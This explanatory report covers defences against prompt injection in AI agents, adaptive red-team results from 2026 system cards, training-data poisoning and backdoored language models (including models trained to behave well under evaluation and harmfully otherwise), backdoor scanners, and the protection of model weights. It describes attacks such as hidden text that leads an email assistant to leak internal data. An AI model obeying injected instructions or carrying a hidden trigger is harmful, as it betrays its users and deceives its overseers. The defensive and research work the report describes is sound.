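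After approval, rate limits restrict how many messages the assistant can send. With a limit of 20 an hour, an attack that spreads through the address book can reach at most 20 people in its first hour, which gives someone a chance to stop it. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agents, also applies rate limits to incoming requests, which slows an attacker who needs many attempts.

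A log records what happened at every stage. David C advises keeping enough detail to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs and every tool call. Attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal them before they succeed. The log will contain a good deal of private mail, so it is another asset to include in the threat model.

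### What a filter's alarms are worth

Input filters are popular because a company can add one without redesigning its product, but their alarms can overwhelm the people who have to deal with them. Suppose a filter detects 99% of attacks, wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and faces one attack in every 10,000 messages. In a million messages there are 100 attacks, of which it catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. The proportion of alarms that are correct is

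99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%

or about one in a hundred. A company whose staff receive 100,000 messages a day would get about 1,010 alarms daily, ten of them real. If an analyst needs three minutes to check each alarm, the company must pay for 50 hours of work a day to find ten attacks.

Better detection would hardly change this. Even if a filter caught every attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct, because harmless mail triggers nearly all of them. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise the figure to about 50%. The original filter would also reach about 50% if attacks became a hundred times more common, at one message in every 100. A vendor's detection rate is therefore of little use to a buyer without the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how often attacks occur.

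The company can still use the filter if its response to each alarm takes little time. The software could switch off the assistant's ability to send until the user has looked at the message, instead of blocking the message or calling an analyst. A false alarm then delays the user by only a few seconds. The filter also misses one attack in a hundred even at its advertised performance, so the company needs to limit what the assistant can do with messages that pass. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* takes the same approach. It treats false alarms as a usability problem and combines the filter with an audit trail and limits on tools.

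### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Filters and training cannot ensure this, because they only make harmful actions less likely. The paper describes six system designs that enforce the restriction even if an attacker controls the model's output, though each limits what the agent can do.

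In the plan-then-execute design, the assistant lists its steps before it reads any mail. For the supplier's request, it would plan to search the correspondence, draft a reply and send it to the supplier. The hidden text cannot add a step, such as forwarding the mailbox to a different address, because the software carries out only the listed steps. It can still influence what happens within a step. If the search can reach the price list, the attacker may get it into the reply, which goes to the account the attacker controls.

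The dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, separates reading from acting. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the supplier's message and drafts the reply, but it has no tools. The software stores the draft under a name, so the privileged model can order "send the draft to the supplier" without reading it. The quarantined model can still write a bad draft or leak any private mail it was given to write the reply.

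CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses part of this weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues classify it as a "code-then-execute" design. A model turns the user's request into a short computer program before any untrusted text arrives. The program can call tools and pass text to a quarantined model for tasks such as finding a date. While the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before each tool call.

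One such rule might allow information from internal documents to go only to colleagues. The software would then stop a reply to the supplier that drew on the internal price list, however the price list got into the draft. It would also stop a legitimate reply that drew on an internal document until the user approved it. Someone has to write and update these rules, and rules that are too strict will produce so many approval requests that people stop reading them. Tracking data may on balance improve approval, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest, because the software can ask about only the few actions that break a rule and explain why. But tracking cannot detect false information. If the supplier's message contains a false delivery date, the assistant may repeat it to the user without breaking any rule about where data may go.

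The remaining designs suit narrower tasks:

- An action selector chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A shop's chatbot might be able to show a customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. Instructions hidden in data cannot affect it, but it can do nothing that its developers did not foresee.
- In a map-reduce design, a separate model reads each document and returns an answer in a strict format. For the recruiter's tool, each model could read one CV and fill in fields such as years of experience, and ordinary code could then rank the applicants. An applicant can still inflate their own entry but cannot make the tool mark down anyone else.
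- Context minimisation removes the user's words once the system has converted them into a query. A customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount then has no influence over how the chatbot presents the price.

The loss of usefulness varies greatly between applications. For an e-mail assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss from planning in advance, because what a stranger writes should seldom determine which actions the assistant takes or in what order. The plan does need some flexibility, because a task such as telling the user's regular collaborators about a holiday involves sending an unknown number of messages to people the assistant has not yet identified. Planning works badly when the user asks the assistant to deal with whatever is in the inbox, because the steps depend on the contents of the mail.

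Coding agents lose more. In the paper's safest design for them, an agent sees outside code only as a formal list of functions, with names of perhaps no more than 30 characters, and cannot read the explanations and examples that programmers depend on. An agent that answers questions from a database can no longer look at its results to judge whether they are sufficient. These assessments come from reasoning about ten example applications, not experiments, so the actual losses could differ.

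Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They advise developers to build agents for particular applications and to combine several designs. Companies still sell general-purpose agents, which rely mostly on training, filters and reviewer models for security. Whether these agents are safe enough for a given use depends on how often attacks on them succeed.

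### Why fixed test sets flatter a defence

Developers can test a defence by running known attacks against the system and counting how many succeed. They can repeat the test on every new version and compare the results. But these attacks were designed for earlier systems, and the developers have usually studied them or trained the new system on similar examples. A high score therefore shows only that the defence stops attacks its developers already knew about. Real attackers choose their attacks after the defence is in place and discard whatever fails.

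An adaptive evaluation reproduces this advantage by testing a defence against attackers who know it and adjust to it. Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 cites their work in its warning that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security".

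Fixed tests also stop being informative once every new model passes them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored at the top of commonly used robustness tests, and OpenAI dropped two older injection tests from the Astra system card for this reason. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model to attack its other models, so that it can generate new attacks as they improve. Against GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that a user typed directly and 3.77% of those hidden in outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Astra failed on 0.21% of the hidden attacks.

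Gray Swan, an outside security company, got a less favourable result when it tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its public contests. It estimated that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. If each attempt succeeded 0.21% of the time, as in OpenAI's internal test with GPT-Red, 15 attempts would succeed at most about 3.2% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks were therefore probably stronger against Astra than GPT-Red's, although the two tests also used different tasks. One likely reason is that OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra, so its internal test resembled the training. Gray Swan's benchmark is a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who could practise on Astra might do better.

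Results from different system cards are also hard to compare. Anthropic's card gives Sol a failure rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, whereas OpenAI's card gives 27.0% because its version of the benchmark included more recent attacks. Anthropic reports 2.0% for its own Opus 5 on the older version. Comparing that figure with Astra's 8.5% would exaggerate the difference between the two models.

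### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic's card includes tests, run with and without controls around the model, in which attackers refined their methods. The first percentage in each cell below is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the fraction shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt. Both models had their step-by-step reasoning switched on.

| Test | Model | Model alone | With added controls |
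|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23/40) | 2.09% (15/40) |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13/40) | 0.18% (4/40) |
| Operating a computer's screen, 200 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7/14) | 5.11% (8/14) |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% (1/14) | 0.25% (1/14) |
| Browsing the web, 10 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81/129) | 0.08% (1/129) |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% (11/129) | 0% (0/129) |

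The browsing test gives the best evidence for controls around the model. The controls cut Opus 4.8's failure rate from almost a third to almost zero, and that of Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, from 29.7% to zero. On these attacks, good controls made up for a model that was much easier to mislead.

The controls helped much less when Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen. In that test and the coding test, the only controls were probes, which inspect incoming content for malicious instructions. The browsing test added a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack had to get past both. This fits the view that developers should check what an agent does as well as what it reads. But the tests also differed in their tasks and attackers, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference in results.

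Anthropic intends the two checks to fail independently. If each misses 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but up to 10% do if the checks tend to miss the same attacks. Two checks that use language models may well share weaknesses, while a rule in ordinary code about permitted recipients is unlikely to have the same ones.

A control can also have very little effect. In earlier tests of its browser extension, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 7.6% of the time with the first set of safeguards. An improved set reduced the success rate to 1.4%.

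Attackers did not succeed in any of the 129 browser scenarios used to test Opus 5, with ten attempts at each. This supports 95% confidence that they would succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios with the same number of attempts. That is a weaker claim than The Decoder's headline, which suggested that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers. Attackers who make more attempts, or choose different kinds of scenario, could do better. Anthropic points out that the tests were harsher than real life in other ways, because its attackers could practise on the test scenarios themselves, while real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target works and risk detection with every failure. The coding results may make Opus 5 look somewhat safer than it is, since the attacker in those tests had practised on earlier models and not on Opus 5.

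Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

### How repeated attempts add up

A low success rate per attempt gives little comfort if attackers can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

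1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 69 attempts and about 63% after 100, the figure used earlier to rank threats to the e-mail assistant. Cutting p to 0.1% reduces the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who can send 1,000 messages still has about a 63% chance. A rate limit on incoming messages therefore protects the assistant in much the same way as a better model does.

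Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if each attempt were independent. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given 38% after ten and more than 99% after a hundred. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern when operating a graphical interface in another test. VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, whereas independent attempts would have made success almost certain within 30.

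The formula overestimates because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If every attack works in one of 100 scenarios and none work in the other 99, the average success rate is 1%, and it remains 1% after a hundred attempts at each scenario. Opus 5 came close to this extreme when it operated a computer's screen without added controls. It failed on 15 of 2,800 attempts, or 0.54%. All 15 failures occurred in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker's success rate was 7.5%. If the failures had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one.

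For the owner of an e-mail assistant, the average result across a developer's scenarios matters less than whether their own system resembles one of the weak scenarios. The owner can find this out only by testing that system with its own tools, permissions and typical messages. The independence formula still gives a rough warning, though it can also underestimate the risk from attackers who learn from their failures.

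The choice of model also makes a large difference. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker that tests models from many developers. In its tests, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan sells security testing and developed some of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, but says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

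The Nvidia model has open weights, and open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers must also supply the filters, action checks and monitoring that a commercial service may include. If it connects the model to a mailbox without these safeguards, it should assume that anyone who can send email to that mailbox can also use the assistant's tools.

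## Protecting training data, model files and weights

A company that connects a downloaded model to a mailbox depends on work it never saw, because somebody else collected the training data, trained the model and published the file. The company may also fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), perhaps on 10,000 sample replies written by contractors. Each time data or a model changes hands, someone may be able to tamper with it, and someone may also try to steal a valuable model.

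### From collected data to a training set

The first control is a provenance record of where each item came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication numbered SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) say that operators need chain-of-custody records from the arrival of data to its influence on a model's weights. Tracing that influence is difficult because training blends the effects of every example. Even so, a record can show which data went into which model. If one contractor turns out to be dishonest, the company can remove that person's 400 replies and retrain. Without the record, it would have to discard all 10,000 replies or keep the bad ones.

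An integrity check shows whether data has changed. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to alter the file and keep the same fingerprint. The company computes the fingerprint when the replies arrive and stores it separately, then recomputes it before training and compares the two. This detects tampering after the replies arrive, but not a reply that was malicious when the contractor wrote it.

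Text from the public web has the same problem on a much larger scale. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted on public web pages has a 0.13% chance of passing through collection and quality filters into a training set. Although this chance is small, 0.13% of the documents in a web collection is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, a public training set.

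Developers filter training data for signs of poisoning, with mixed results. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of captioned images, suppressed a variety of attacks across 19 test configurations. However, it also removed harmless examples from clean collections, and adaptive attacks remained a problem. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that most filter settings caught no poisoned examples in tests on contributed fine-tuning data.

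In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose that the most heavily protected AI laboratories keep outside data in an isolated staging area until it passes automated checks and human review. They acknowledge that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem. One person could review the company's 10,000 replies in about four weeks, at a minute each, but a web collection is too large for people to read.

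### How much tampered data matters

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens, they would have to supply 260 million tokens, and more for larger models. Large models therefore seemed to be protected by the volume of their clean data.

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The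 poisoned documents were meant to teach the models a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish when a trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the 260 million in the example above. They made up 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was similar. In smaller experiments on fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data.

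Developers therefore cannot count on clean data to dilute an attack, but an imperfect filter can still help. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, 25 of the 250 remain, well below the 100 that failed in the study. The attacker would need ten times as many documents to compensate, which can make the attack harder to carry out and easier to notice.

The study left several questions open. A harmful behaviour might need more examples than gibberish, which is simple. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not test whether an outsider could. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, although further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor in one experiment. The results might not hold for the largest commercial models, which have far more than 13 billion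 parameters.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, including some poisoned documents, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's command, and it survived the clean training. When 0.1% of the original data was poisoned, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. All three had trained on the same amount of data, so the difference probably came from their size. With another kind of trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

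The main result required a poison share of 0.1%, which is 100 million tokens here, about 240 times the amount in the 2025 study's 250 documents. The attack still had some success on the largest model at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, but the 92.7% figure doesn't measure the effect of so little poison.

Other work suggests that 250 is not a universal threshold. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used fine-tuning to plant another harmless behaviour, answering in German under a certain condition. One model learned it from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Another did not learn it from 750 poisoned examples in a training set of 30,000, and with 3,000 it showed the behaviour at a rate of only 42.7%. A large amount of clean data could weaken the effect of 500 poisoned examples, while a moderate amount sometimes strengthened it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*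 (2026) also treats the effect of scale as dependent on the training regime. A developer who finds 100 suspicious documents should therefore not assume that they are too few to matter.

### Checking a model before using it

A trained model is stored as one or more files that other people can download. Guo and Tomlinson report that incidents involving malicious models on sharing sites such as Hugging Face have increased significantly. Attackers can also target the software around a model. In December 2022, they targeted PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, through a malicious version of a component it depended on.

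Some older model file formats store program objects and can run code as they load, so opening a model file can harm a computer even if nobody uses the model. Safer formats, such as safetensors, contain only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. A company can refuse other formats or open them only on an isolated machine. A safe format doesn't protect against a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights themselves.

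A digital signature protects the file on its way from the publisher to the user. The publisher computes the file's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed. The signature does not show how the model was trained, so a publisher who unknowingly used poisoned data will issue a valid signature for a backdoored model. If a company fine-tunes or compresses the model, the original signature no longer matches, and the company should sign the new file itself.

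The company should also keep an inventory of components, often called a bill of materials. For the e-mail assistant, it would list the original model and its version, the contractors' replies, the software libraries and the add-ons, with a fingerprint for each. If a supplier later announces that a model was compromised, staff can then find within minutes every product that uses it. According to National Law Review, NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile makes updating inventories an immediate practical task and extends supplier checks to the provenance and integrity of their data. An inventory still depends on what suppliers disclose, and many disclose little about their training data.

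Before the assistant goes into service, a person has to approve the exact version that will run. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a technical mechanism that requires this approval, because weak controls can lead a company to deploy the wrong model by accident. Software that compares the running model's fingerprint with the approved one can also detect whether someone has swapped the file since approval.

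### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Ordinary tests find a backdoor only if they happen to include its trigger. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need more than 300 million years to try them all. A trigger can also be ordinary text. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier research by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation and harmfully in other circumstances, such as when their instructions included a particular year.

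Testers may not know which behaviour to look for. Gibberish is obvious, but a small security flaw in code the model wrote looks like an ordinary mistake. Standard ability tests did not reveal the backdoor in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, where the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%.

Researchers can do better by examining a model's weights and internal calculations. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for models with open weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well on a backdoor that made models write insecure code, because the output varies, but it still reconstructed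 a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

On those figures, a clean scan is useful evidence but not proof. If one downloaded model in 100 had a fixed-output backdoor like those in the test, a clean result would reduce the chance that a model had one to about one in 800. Thirteen clean models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate well, since a true rate as high as 21% would be compatible with the result at 95% confidence. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the test does not show how the scanner would perform on larger models. The scanner also does not inspect an agent's stored memory or the software around the model.

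Other methods can help detect a backdoor without identifying its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor linked to deployment. Its method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. This would give an investigator a lead without confirming that the backdoor exists. Probes that read a model's internal activity have also detected, with high accuracy, when specially built test models were about to misbehave. They could serve as an alarm while a model runs.

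A model with a backdoor can sometimes be salvaged. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that specialised training has reduced backdoors in some models, even when their triggers were unknown. The company with the e-mail assistant would still usually do better to choose another model, and it should keep the assistant's permissions narrow even if a scan finds no backdoor.

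### RAND's security levels

The developer of a closed model also has to keep its weights secret. Training a model is expensive and running it is cheap, so stealing the weights can be very profitable. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could strip out safeguards stored in the weights and distribute an unrestricted version. The developer could not then monitor or recall the copies.

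RAND, a non-profit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from AI companies. Its report defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, access logs, multifactor authentication |
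| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Very few people with access; approval by several people; interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption that protects weights during use |
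| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Extreme isolation and other measures that developers have yet to build |

SL3 is the first level that addresses insider threats. A company at SL2 may have good passwords and well-guarded servers and still lose its weights to an employee with legitimate access. Much of RAND's guidance for SL3 therefore aims to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights and to let them work through software that doesn't give them the whole file.

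The large size of weight files helps the defender. RAND estimated that the weights of the largest models took up terabytes. An attacker could copy a 2-terabyte file over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in less than three minutes, but the transfer would take 23 days if the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second. This would give staff time to notice the transfer, and the limit would hold even if the attacker controlled all the software. But a public service has to send answers to its customers continuously, so its limit cannot be arbitrarily low.

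RAND presented the levels as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard. It judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Even SL5 requires only that one could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most attacks by such a state.

### Where developers and governments stand in 2026

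Developers have adopted RAND's terms for security levels more readily than the highest levels themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic security standard, ASL-3, which resembles RAND's SL3. It is meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and states' broad, untargeted campaigns. Anthropic expected later models to need a higher standard that protects against theft by states.

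GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's 2026 policy treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, since otherwise it might fall behind without making anyone safer. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. However, reaching SL4 now depends partly on other companies, which can all make the same argument.

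Outsiders cannot easily check which security level a company has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, pointed out that laboratories do not publish their level and said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Keeping weights off these laptops is an SL2 measure.

Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft puts the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, allows only approved and signed code to run there, and physically limits outgoing data. It also requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models.

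Such isolation would be burdensome. Each enclave must be in a single building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media, so training one model across several sites may be impractical. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although the draft says this does not imply endorsement. A related proposal, IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a US national effort.

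The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argued in February that data centres for the most advanced models are a distinct class of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value and are targets for states and sophisticated insiders. The US government has begun with technical guidance. In NIST's SP 800-239, published in July, Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and conclude that there are no established standards specifically for AI data centres yet.

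Their draft divides a data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. It recommends "zero trust", which means continuously checking every user, device and program instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. It also recommends confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the data centre's own operators. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling, staff and the wider supply chain to a separate project. A data centre that followed all of it could therefore still be compromised by a bribed technician.

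SP 800-239 is voluntary and does not assign security levels. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects that the final version may be incorporated into procurement rules and contracts, as earlier NIST guidance has been.

A rival might also want the methods and know-how that improve models, which can leak even if the weights are secure. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five security levels for them, parallel to those for weights. An employee can reveal such an insight in a brief conversation, which is impossible with a terabyte of weights.

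### Imitation through the public interface

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In model extraction by distillation, the competitor sends the model many queries and trains another model on the answers. The new model only approximates the original, whereas someone who steals the weights gets all of the original's abilities. Guo and Tomlinson list this kind of extraction as a separate threat and cite cases that Anthropic has reported.

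Most controls on weights, such as isolated vaults, staff vetting and encrypted storage, do not stop an imitator who uses the same interface as paying customers. The developer has to look for patterns across queries instead, such as automated requests that cover a subject systematically. Guo and Tomlinson advise logging queries and answers so that operators can detect such patterns. RAND includes limits on queries per account at SL3, but an imitator with many accounts can stay below them.

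These controls also affect honest customers, since a researcher who tests a model with 50,000 questions may look much like an imitator. A developer who withholds the model from the public avoids the problem but gives up the income. Controls will therefore probably only make imitation harder, whereas a developer can reasonably aim to prevent theft altogether.

### Open weights

Some developers publish their weights, which Guo and Tomlinson say lets users study and adapt a model, avoid the cost of training their own, and run it on their own computers. A hospital that runs a model itself does not have to send patients' records to an outside company. It can also keep using a version it has tested, whereas a commercial service may change or withdraw its model.

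Openness also helps security research. Souly and colleagues ran many of their poisoning experiments on Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the code, intermediate versions and final weights. Microsoft built its backdoor scanner for open-weight models. Outsiders cannot check a closed model's weights for tampering if they can reach the model only through its public interface.

The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that publication cannot be undone. Everyone who downloads the model can do what a thief could do with stolen weights. RAND points out that securing particular copies has no value once a model is public. It concludes that the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. This approach allows most models to be published and a few withheld, but it requires judging each model's abilities before release.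 However, RAND described the methods for assessing large-scale risks to society as being at an early stage.

Publishing a model's weights ends the need to keep them secret but makes integrity checks more important. Thousands of copies and modified versions of a popular open model may circulate, and a signature lets a user tell the original from an altered one. Outsiders cannot check the training data for poison unless the developer also publishes the data or a detailed provenance record. If someone finds a flaw later, the developer can release a corrected model but cannot replace the copies already in use. Each company using the model has to find its own copies and decide whether to update them.

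## How policy researchers judge the risk

A company deciding how much to spend on isolated vaults and backdoor scans needs to know how likely attacks are and how much harm they would do. Policy researchers have studied both questions since before ChatGPT appeared, but with far less evidence than researchers of ordinary cybercrime have.

An early attempt was a workshop held in July 2022 by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme on geopolitics and technology. Musser and colleagues published a report on it the following April. The participants included security staff and red-team specialists from companies, academics who study attacks on AI, lawyers, and government officials who oversee AI. The report's 17 authors included people from Microsoft, Nvidia and MITRE, and staff from OpenAI and Meta also took part in the workshop. Most participants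 supported the recommendations, although individual authors did not necessarily endorse every one. The report is good evidence of what well-placed specialists believed, but it does not measure the risk.

### Four differences from ordinary software flaws

Participants thought that existing security procedures could cover many AI vulnerabilities, but they identified four ways these vulnerabilities differ from flaws in ordinary software. They met four months before ChatGPT came out, and the differences do not all apply equally to today's language models and agents.

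One difference is that AI vulnerabilities generally come from an interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which makes them hard to predict before training ends. This is clearly true of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. It is less true of prompt injection, which affects models trained on very different data because they all read instructions and documents as one sequence. Musser and colleagues came close to this point in an endnote, observing that the usual methods for separating input from code do not generally seem to work for AI. They also warned that nobody can test every possible input, a problem that language models have made worse.

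Participants also expected AI flaws to be expensive or impossible to patch. Fixing one may require retraining the model, which can make it perform worse on ordinary inputs and introduce new flaws. They predicted that companies would more often keep systems with known flaws in service, and this has happened with prompt injection. OpenAI sells agents while admitting that the problem may never be fully solved. But a company can often protect the system without retraining the model. Within minutes, it can withdraw an agent's permission to send e-mail. In Anthropic's browser tests, controls around the model stopped almost all attacks.

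Another difference was that a flaw in a model may be short-lived or local. Musser and colleagues were thinking of companies that continually retrain a model on new data, or that adapt a central model separately on many devices, so that an attack on one version may fail on another. But a great many people use the same version of a commercial chatbot, so a successful attack may work against all of them until the developer responds. Attacks can also outlast a version. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with attacks from its public contests, and some still worked. Agents often differ locally in their tools, so a model that is harmless at one company may be able to read every employee's mail at another.

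Finally, it is often unclear what counts as a flaw. A person wearing sunglasses may be trying to defeat facial recognition or may just be outdoors. Similarly, if a supplier asks an e-mail assistant to send an invoice to another department, the right response depends on what the user would want. Some cases, though, are clearer with agents than with classifiers. If a stranger's message makes the assistant send out a confidential price list, the assistant has plainly broken a security policy.

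Participants did not think these differences justified separate procedures for AI. They also saw no need yet for new anti-hacking laws, and asked regulators to explain how existing powers apply.

### What laboratory tests can and cannot measure

The expected loss used earlier to rank threats depends on three quantities:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average cost of a success

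Laboratory tests mainly provide evidence about how likely an attack is to succeed. The broadest recent review of this evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a UK government publication with more than 90 authors. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the review found that technical safeguards are improving but people can still get around them, for example through prompt injection. Aikido, a security vendor, describes a chart in the review covering major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The chart shows that the success rate of prompt injection fell over that period but remained relatively high, and that attacks on many models succeeded after relatively few attempts. An update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had also noted the decline.

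The best models have improved since then, but Gray Swan's December 2026 results varied so widely between models that an industry average would be of little use to a buyer.

Even an exact success rate doesn't show how many attacks will be attempted. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs a company £50,000. Ten attempts a year would cost it £10,000 on average, while 1,000 would cost £1 million. The company needs evidence from outside the laboratory to estimate how many attempts it faces.

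### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft team interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said that the subject "looks futuristic" compared with fraudulent e-mail and malicious software.

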